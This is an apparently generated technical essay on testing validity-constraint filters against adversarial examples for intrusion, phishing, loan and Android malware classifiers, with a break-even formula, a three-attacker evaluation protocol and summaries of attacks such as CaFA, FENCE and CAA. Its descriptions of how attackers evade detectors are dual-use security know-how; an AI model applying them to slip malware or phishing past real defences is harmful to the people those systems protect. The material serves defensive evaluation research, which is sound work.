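Sheatsley and colleagues did not combine their separately measured false rejection rates, 1.7% on the intrusion data and 0.45% on the phishing data, with the accuracy results, but the combination is simple. If a rejected genuine input counts as an error, and the classifier would have labelled the rejected inputs as accurately as the rest, clean accuracy becomes

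$$a\,(1 - r)$$

where *a* is the clean accuracy without the filter and *r* is the false rejection rate. On the intrusion data it falls from 70% to 68.8%, and on the phishing data from 94% to 93.6%. Under this way of counting, a filter can never raise clean accuracy, because rejecting an input that the classifier would have mislabelled only replaces one error with another.

### The share of attacks at which a filter pays

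The filter loses a little accuracy on genuine inputs and gains some on attacks, so its net effect depends on the mixture. Let

- *p* be the share of all inputs that are adversarial examples,
- *a* be the classifier's accuracy on genuine inputs,
- *b* be its accuracy on adversarial examples,
- *r* be the share of genuine inputs that the filter rejects,
- *c* be the share of adversarial examples that it rejects.

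Without the filter, overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

With the filter, a rejected adversarial example counts as correct and a rejected genuine input as an error. If the classifier is equally accurate on rejected and accepted inputs of each kind, overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a\,(1-r) + p\,\bigl[c + (1-c)\,b\bigr]$$

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the change that the filter makes:

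$$p\,c\,(1-b) - (1-p)\,a\,r$$

The first term covers attacks that would have fooled the classifier and that the filter stops. The second covers genuine inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly and that the filter rejects. The two are equal when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a\,r}{c\,(1-b)}$$

Above this share of attacks the filter raises overall accuracy, and below it the filter lowers it.

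For the phishing data, *a* is 0.94 and *r* is 0.0045. Suppose *c* is 0.40, the share of PGD's examples that the solver could not repair, and *b* is an illustrative 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.00423 divided by 0.20, or 0.021, so the filter raises accuracy if more than about 2% of inputs are attacks. If the attacker satisfies the constraints almost every time, as with CSP, *c* might be 0.02, an illustrative value for the few examples that remain invalid when a solver repairs "nearly 100%" of them. The right-hand side then rises to 0.423, and the filter raises accuracy only if more than about 30% of inputs are attacks.

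With 10,000 inputs, of which 5% are attacks, the counts are:

| | *c* = 0.40 | *c* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the inputs | 500 | 500 |
| Attacks that the filter rejects | 200 | 10 |
| Of these, attacks that would have fooled the classifier | 100 | 5 |
| Genuine inputs that the filter rejects | 43 | 43 |
| Of these, inputs the classifier would have labelled correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Net change in correct results | +60 | −35 |
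| Change in overall accuracy | +0.6 points | −0.35 points |

In the first column, the filter raises robust accuracy by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, but raises overall accuracy by only 0.6 points because just one input in 20 is an attack.

The intrusion filter needs a higher share of attacks before it improves accuracy, since it rejects genuine inputs nearly four times as often. With *a* at 0.70, *r* at 0.017 and the same illustrative *b* of 0.5, it improves accuracy when attacks exceed 5.6% of inputs if it catches 40% of them, and when they exceed 54% if it catches 2%. Both catch rates are illustrative for this dataset.

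### Assumptions behind the formula

The denominator *c*(1 − *b*) is the gain in robust accuracy. A defender who has measured that gain can use it directly, without knowing *b* or *c* or assuming that the classifier is equally accurate on caught and uncaught attacks. The reported 34% could mean percentage points, in which case the phishing filter breaks even when attacks make up 1.2% of its inputs, or it could mean 34% more than the accuracy under attack, in which case the gain is 10 points and the filter breaks even at 4.0%.

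The assumption about accuracy on caught and uncaught attacks matters when *b* and *c* come from separate tests. Strong attacks tend to both fool the classifier and break constraints. In that case the filter catches mainly harmful attacks, and it takes fewer attacks than the formula suggests for the filter to raise overall accuracy. It takes more if the filter catches mainly clumsy attacks that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway. Among genuine inputs, the filter may well reject unusual pages that the classifier also gets wrong, in which case it loses fewer correct labels than *a* × *r*.

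The filter rejected only 14 pages, so the true false rejection rate on the phishing data could easily be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.75%. With *c* at 0.40 and *b* at 0.5, the break-even share is then between about 1% and 3.5%. A defender can narrow this range with little effort by running the filter on a larger sample of genuine pages.

The values of *r* and *c* also come from different theories, *r* from one learned on the training data alone and *c* from one learned on all the data. If both use the same ranges, the theory learned on the training data contains every clause of the other and would leave at least as many attacks invalid. Against this attacker, the true *c* for the filter with the 0.45% false rejection rate is therefore probably a little above 0.40.

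In the formula, *p* is the share of inputs that somebody has altered to evade the classifier. "Genuine" inputs are the unaltered ones, including ordinary phishing pages whose creators did not adapt them to the detector. If 10% of the linked pages a mail provider checks are phishing, but only one in 20 of those is an adversarial example, then *p* is 0.5% and the filter lowers accuracy in both of the phishing cases above.

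Counting errors treats a blocked legitimate page and a missed phishing page as equally bad. If letting an attack through costs *w* times as much as rejecting a genuine input, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a\,r}{w\,c\,(1-b)}$$

With *w* = 10, the phishing filter that catches only 2% of attacks breaks even when about 4% of inputs are attacks, instead of 30%. The weight can also be below 1, since a network operator who could cut off a hospital's traffic by mistake may consider one false rejection worse than one missed probe.

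The 0.40 value for *c* applies only where attackers submit feature vectors directly. If the detector extracts its own features, the filter catches only attacks that are possible but unlike past data, and neither of Sheatsley and colleagues' attacks measures how common those are. If the filter catches none, *c* is zero, and no share of attacks is high enough to offset the false rejections.

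## Testing against attackers who satisfy the constraints

A filter built from learned constraints may stop most attacks by people who don't know it exists but almost none by someone who has a copy of its rules. Testing with ordinary PGD measures only how well the filter stops attackers who don't know about it.

### Three attackers

A defender can cover the range with three simulated attackers:

| Attacker | Method | What the result measures |
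|---|---|---|
| Ignores the constraints | Runs a standard attack such as PGD on the classifier | Protection against attackers who have not adapted |
| Learns constraints from similar data | Collects genuine inputs, learns a theory from them and attacks within it | Protection while the defender's theory stays secret |
| Knows the defender's constraints | Searches for mislabelled inputs that the defender's own theory accepts | Protection once the theory is known |

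Let *S*(*x*) be the set of inputs that the budget allows an attacker to reach from *x*, and let *A* again be the set of inputs that the theory accepts. If a rejection counts as a success for the defender, an attack on *x* can succeed only if the classifier mislabels some input that lies in both sets. The accuracy that no attacker can take away is therefore

$$R^{*} = \Pr\bigl[\,f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x) \cap A\,\bigr]$$

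where *f* is the classifier and *y* the correct label. The first attacker searches all of *S*(*x*) and lands in *A* only by luck. The second searches the region that a different theory accepts. Both can miss mislabelled inputs in *A*, so accuracy against them can be far above *R*\*. The third attacker searches exactly the set in the formula. An exhaustive search would give *R*\* itself, a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker with the same budget. A search that stops early gives a figure that is too high, so even the third attacker is only as informative as the attack behind it.

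In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and found that adaptive attacks defeated all ten.

Keeping the theory secret may add little protection. With the clause learner, a genuine observation can only delete clauses. An attacker who holds part of the defender's data and uses the same ranges therefore learns a theory at least as strict as the defender's, so any input that satisfies it also passes the defender's filter. In the protocol and service example, an attacker who has observed only SSH over TCP and NTP over UDP learns a theory that accepts only those two combinations. This attacker has fewer inputs to search, but the filter rejects none of them. The guarantee weakens if the attacker's data come from another network, which may contain combinations the defender has never observed. It fails for approximate denial constraints,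 because a different sample can add rules as well as remove them.

### Running the test

1. Divide the genuine data into three parts. Learn the defender's classifier and constraints from one part, give another to the second attacker, and keep the last for testing.
2. Set the highest acceptable false positive rate before running any attack, counting both the filter's rejections and the classifier's own false alarms. Adjust the defence until it complies.
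3. Attack only inputs that somebody would want to disguise, such as phishing pages, and only those that the defended system catches when unaltered.
4. Give each attacker at least one gradient attack and one search attack, and tune them to the defended system. If any attempt within the budget produces an accepted, mislabelled input, count that input as lost.
5. Repeat the test without the filter, and again with random changes of the same size.
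6. If the defender extracts the features, turn a sample of the successful vectors into real objects and check that they still work.

The third step affects how to read the results. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack's success rate only if every attacked input was correctly classified before the attack. If a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and an attack disguises 60 of those 80, the attack's success rate is 75%, but the detector's robust accuracy on the 100 apps is 20%, not 25%.

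Comparing an attack with the random changes in the fifth step shows whether it exploits the model or merely disturbs it. Nassiri and colleagues made this comparison on network intrusion data. One of their targets was TabICL, a tabular foundation model. Such models are pre-trained on many artificial tables and classify new rows using labelled examples supplied with them. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the attack fooled TabICL 35.1 percentage points more often than random noise at the smallest budget, but only 0.6 points more often at the largest. On a second dataset, N-BaIoT, the advantage over noise reached 54.3 points against another foundation model, TabPFN-2.5. The attack enforced no relationships among features, so these results apply only to the first attacker. A filter might reject many of the altered flows, and the same comparison would show whether it rejects random noise just as often.

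### Attacks that stay within the rules

The defence did badly in an early test against an attacker who knew the constraints. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on NSL-KDD and on UNSW-NB15, a later intrusion dataset with nine kinds of attack. They learned which features can occur with each protocol. For example, a feature is allowed in TCP flows if at least one TCP flow in the training data has it.

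The attack changes one feature at a time and restores validity after each change. If it switches a UDP flow to FTP, a file-transfer service that runs over TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP flows cannot have. It made malicious flows look benign in more than 95% of attempts, about the same success rate as on pictures of digits and traffic signs, which have no such constraints. On one network trained on NSL-KDD, the attack changed an average of about four of the 123 inputs.

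That network was a weak detector even before the attack. It labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious flows in this part of the test data (39%) as benign, so the success rate covers only the other 3,884. The constraints were also loose, since they allowed 112 features in TCP flows. A malicious flow that changes its protocol and service may be valid but no longer do what the intruder wanted.

In the 2022 journal version, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues again concluded that network constraints do not appear to add robustness. This seems to contradict the gain of up to 34% that the same group reported in 2021, but the attacks were different. The attack behind the 2022 conclusion restored validity after every change, while the 2021 PGD attack changed many features and repaired the input only once, at the end.

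Ben-Tov and colleagues provide the best evidence on which result to believe. Their attack, CaFA, matches the second attacker in the protocol, who knows the classifier and has a sample of data from which to mine constraints. CaFA first runs a version of PGD for tabular data that scales each change to the feature's normal variation and keeps the number of changed features low, so that fewer constraints are broken. A solver then repairs the remaining violations while trying to preserve the wrong label.

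When the team ran the adapted PGD under learned clauses of the kind Sheatsley and colleagues used, 87.6% of the examples were both valid and misclassified, compared with a highest rate of 60% in the 2021 study. If every other example counts as a success for the defender, robust accuracy falls from 40% to 12.4%. The comparison is not exact, because each team trained its own networks and the ranges differed, but most of the 34% gain seems to have depended on a weak attack.

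CaFA normally uses denial constraints instead of clauses, and the team tested it on bank marketing, income and phishing data. In a phishing test, they could turn CaFA's examples into real web pages more successfully than examples from earlier attacks. Stricter constraints therefore helped the attacker in this test by steering the search away from pages that nobody could build.

An attacker who can write down the relationships between features exactly doesn't need a solver. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) groups features into families that must change together. The attack picks the feature with the steepest gradient, changes it and recomputes the rest of its family. If the total change exceeds the budget, it halves the step and tries again.

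Suppose a detector uses the number of connections on one port, the total bytes sent and the average bytes per connection. A hijacked computer has made 10 connections and sent 50,000 bytes, an average of 5,000. To raise the total, the attacker adds 12 connections of 1,000 bytes each. This makes 22 connections and 62,000 bytes, so the average must fall to 2,818. FENCE changes all three values together, and the result corresponds to traffic the attacker can send.

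Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on detectors of botnet traffic and malicious internet domains, and found that adding 12 connections could be enough to make malicious traffic look benign to a detector. Models trained on data with a smaller share of attacks were more vulnerable, which is a concern because attacks are rare in most real traffic. In the training experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, adversarial training without a filter protected botnet detectors completely against FENCE on all three datasets.

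### Stronger attacks and the TabularBench models

CAPGD, the gradient attack that recomputes derived features after each step, is fast but misses many valid adversarial examples. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined it with the genetic search MoEvA2 in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MoEvA2 only on inputs for which CAPGD found no valid adversarial example. CAA reduced accuracy by up to 21.7% compared with MoEvA2 alone. Compared with CAPGD alone, it reduced accuracy by up to 96.1%, so a defender who tested only with CAPGD could have judged a nearly defenceless model to be robust.

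Simonetto and colleagues then used CAA as the standard attack in TabularBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 models, seven defences and five applications in finance, healthcare and security. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares five neural network designs from TabularBench with two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three of the benchmark's datasets: loans (LCLD), web addresses (URL) and intensive-care patients (WIDS). The attacker knows both the model and the constraints.

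The table gives robust accuracy under CAA before and after hardening. Hardening means adversarial training for the ordinary networks. For the foundation models, it means replacing some of the labelled examples in their input with correctly labelled adversarial examples.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.6% → 52.3% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| STG | 52.6% → 13.4% | 56.9% → 89.8% | 63.6% → 45.1% |
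| TabNet | 0.3% → 0.0% | 9.1% → 91.8% | 5.5% → 58.5% |
| TabTransformer | 5.6% → 69.9% | 8.3% → 52.9% | 46.0% → 65.2% |
| VIME | 2.8% → 10.2% | 47.1% → 67.8% | 50.3% → 52.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% → 41.2% | 25.2% → 69.4% | 30.8% → 51.5% |
| TabICL | 10.2% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 75.6% | 30.5% → 54.7% |

Although the attack had to satisfy the constraints throughout, it still brought most of the undefended models far below their clean accuracy, so constraints alone did not make these models robust. Hardening usually helped, but on the loan data it ruined two of the five ordinary networks. Both foundation models improved on all three datasets, though neither had the best result on any of them.

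Robust accuracy here covers only the positive class, such as phishing addresses, so a model can score well by labelling nearly everything positive. TabNet's improvement on the patient data looks suspicious because adversarial training also raised the share of unaltered positive cases it recognised from 79.7% to 98.4%, and the table does not show how many false alarms it produced.

Hardening TabPFNv2 with examples from the weaker attack, CAPGD, made it look robust but barely helped against CAA. On web addresses, its accuracy under CAPGD rose from 47.6% to 94.7%, while its accuracy under CAA rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%. Accuracy under CAA can fall further if the attack runs longer. Its genetic search normally runs for 100 generations, and on web addresses the robust accuracy of both foundation models fell by more than half between 50 and 200 generations.

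In the same study, the attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the model. On the loan data, TabPFNv2 recognised 59.6% of unaltered positive cases. When the attacker built examples on a copy of the model with a tenth of its labelled rows, accuracy fell to 46.0%. With different rows from the same dataset it fell to 32.6%, and with the exact rows to 9.2%. A test using only the first two attackers, who had limited access to the model, would have missed much of the weakness.

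### Android detectors with few false alarms

The closest published comparison of unaware and informed attackers concerns Android malware. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested detectors that use a second model to flag adversarial examples. The second model scores how suspicious an app's feature vector looks, and the system treats the app as malware if the score exceeds a threshold. A constraint filter has the same structure, but its score measures rule violations.

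The informed attack minimises three things together: the evidence that the app is malware, the amount by which the second model's score exceeds its threshold, and the number of changed features. In simplified form, it looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ \ L(x', \text{benign}) + C\,\max\bigl(g(x') - \tau,\ 0\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{d}\,(\text{features changed})$$

where *g* is the second model, *τ* its threshold, *d* the number of features and *C* a weight that the attack adjusts as it runs. The unaware attack leaves out the middle term. The dataset, Malscan, has 23,196 apps, about half of them malware.

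| Defence with a second model | Attack success, unaware | Attack success, informed | Genuine apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 91.8% | 100% | 5.5% |
| DLA | 94.2% | 100% | 4.3% |
| DNN⁺ | 61.4% | 100% | 6.2% |
| ICNN | 97.9% | 100% | 10.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.3% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

PAD-SMA, which also trains both of its models on adversarial examples, looked almost unbeatable against the unaware attacker. In earlier tests, it kept more than 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient attacks. Those attacks produced fractional values that had to be rounded to zeros and ones, and careless rounding destroyed much of their effect. Whether any attack in an evaluation suits the data is therefore more important than the number of attacks.

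These defences flagged between 4% and 11% of genuine apps, which would be unacceptable in an app store. A 2025 competition at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning disqualified any entry to its attack tracks that flagged more than 1% of genuine apps. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the results. The entrants trained their classifiers on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the classifiers on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022.

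In one track, the attacker knew which features the detector used, saw its confidence scores, and changed up to 100 features in the feature vector. In another, the attacker altered the apps themselves without changing what they do, and knew neither the model nor its features.

| Detector | Genuine apps flagged | Unaltered malware detected | After changes to the vector | After changes to the real app |
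|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust won the vector track. It passes each app through two differently trained networks in sequence, so an attacker who fools one still has to fool the other. Outside the official competition, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran it on the altered real apps.

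The DREBIN result shows that valid adversarial examples are plentiful for an ordinary detector. The altered apps still worked, and the detection rate fell from 77.3% to 3.8%. DeepTrust's 77.7% is harder to interpret because real apps may be harder to disguise than vectors, but the attacker in that track also knew much less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to alter real apps with full knowledge of DeepTrust's networks and thresholds.

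The cap matters because a defender can increase robustness by accepting more false alarms. One of DeepTrust's two networks, used alone, caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes to the vector, compared with 43.3% for the full system, but it flagged 1.7% of genuine apps, too many to qualify. Bostani's constraint filter rejected at least 4.3% of genuine apps, so it would not have qualified either.

No published study appears to have run all three attackers against a filter of learned validity constraints with false positives capped in this way.

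### When valid adversarial examples remain

Suppose a genuine benign input lies within the attack budget of a malicious one, and the classifier labels the benign input correctly. A theory that accepts all genuine inputs must accept this one, so an attacker who copies its feature values passes both the filter and the classifier. Adding rules cannot prevent this without also rejecting the genuine input.

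Before building any attack, a defender can search for the nearest benign neighbours of each malicious input and count the inputs that have one within the attacker's budget. If 30 of 100 malicious inputs have a benign neighbour within the budget that the classifier labels correctly, robust accuracy on those 100 inputs cannot exceed 70%. The count should leave out neighbours that differ in features the attacker cannot change, and those whose values would stop the attack from working.

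Many good and bad loans in the loan data must look alike, because the undefended networks in the 2025 comparison scored only about 25 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect classification. CAA brought four of the five networks below 6% accuracy on these data. This overlap is only part of the explanation, because CAA also brought three of the five to about 10% accuracy on the web addresses, where they had scored between 84 and 89 on the same scale.

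An attack's success also depends on how many features the attacker controls. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues fixed random sets of NSL-KDD's 41 features and let the attack change only the rest. They took the 317 malicious flows that the network had classified with the most confidence and tried 55,723 combinations of features, for about 17.7 million attacks. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was still just under 50%. This partly answers the objection that a changed flow may no longer do harm. Even if most features had to stay fixed to preserve the attack, changing the others was often enough to evade the network. However, the five features were chosen at random, and those a real intruder controls could be more or less useful.

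Few valid examples remain when exact rules connect the features that the attacker can change. In a loan application, for example, one formula connects the amount, rate, length and instalment, so an applicant can choose only three of them freely. If the lender sets the rate and length, the applicant can choose only the amount, which determines the instalment. If the contract also fixes the amount, the applicant cannot change any of the four fields without breaking the formula or the contract's terms.

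An attacker who controls 12 independent yes-or-no features can make 4,095 different changes to an app. If the 12 features instead form three groups whose members must appear together, and the app starts with none of them, only seven changes are valid. The defender can run all seven through the classifier and compute *R*\* exactly for these features. Even 20 independent features give only about a million combinations per app, so checking every combination is practical for a small sample of apps.

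The learned rules must also be true to be useful. A set of rules can leave attackers little room simply by rejecting almost every input, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found with their strictest set of denial constraints.

### What the attacker has to pay

Proponents of constraints reply that a smaller attack surface makes evasion harder, even if some valid adversarial examples remain. An attacker who must change 30 features instead of four has more work to do and more chances to break the malware.

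Researchers have mostly measured this cost by counting changed features. The table shows the informed attack's success at different budgets in Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests. The first two defended networks used only adversarial training, one with a single attack and the other with a mixture of attacks.

| Detector | Success with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes when successful | Genuine apps flagged |
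|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 3.1% |
| Trained on one attack | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 | 6.5% |
| Trained on a mixture | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 | 10.4% |

Adversarial training considerably increased the number of features an attacker had to change, but it also caused more false alarms. The four defences that only added a second model left the median at four features, the same as with no defence. This is a poor sign for constraint filters, which have the same structure, although a filter with exact rules might do better. When Bostani and colleagues built learned dependencies into the detector's features, PiAttack had to add an average of 86 features per app instead of nine.

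The number of changed features is a crude measure of an attacker's effort. Adding an unused permission to an app takes one line in its manifest, and a program can open FENCE's 12 extra connections in moments, but changing a verified income on a loan application may require forged documents. CaFA measures effort by combining the number of changed features with the size of each change relative to normal variation. This works for any dataset but doesn't account for how hard it is to forge documents.

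An attacker can also find one set of changes that disguises many different flows, then reuse it with almost no extra work until the defender retrains. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues looked for such sets by counting which features their attack changed most often, and in which direction. They then applied the most common changes to new flows while respecting the constraints. Changing three features was sometimes enough to get more than 80% of the test inputs misclassified. These sets of changes also worked against other neural networks trained on separate parts of the data, an average of 97% of the time.

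A defence that only slows the attacker's search may lose its value when a faster attack appears. CAA, for example, needed up to five times less computing time than MoEvA2 alone. The labour an attack requires is probably a more lasting obstacle, but it is rarely measured. A defender can estimate it in the last step of the test by recording how long it takes to turn each successful vector into a working page or app, with and without the filter.
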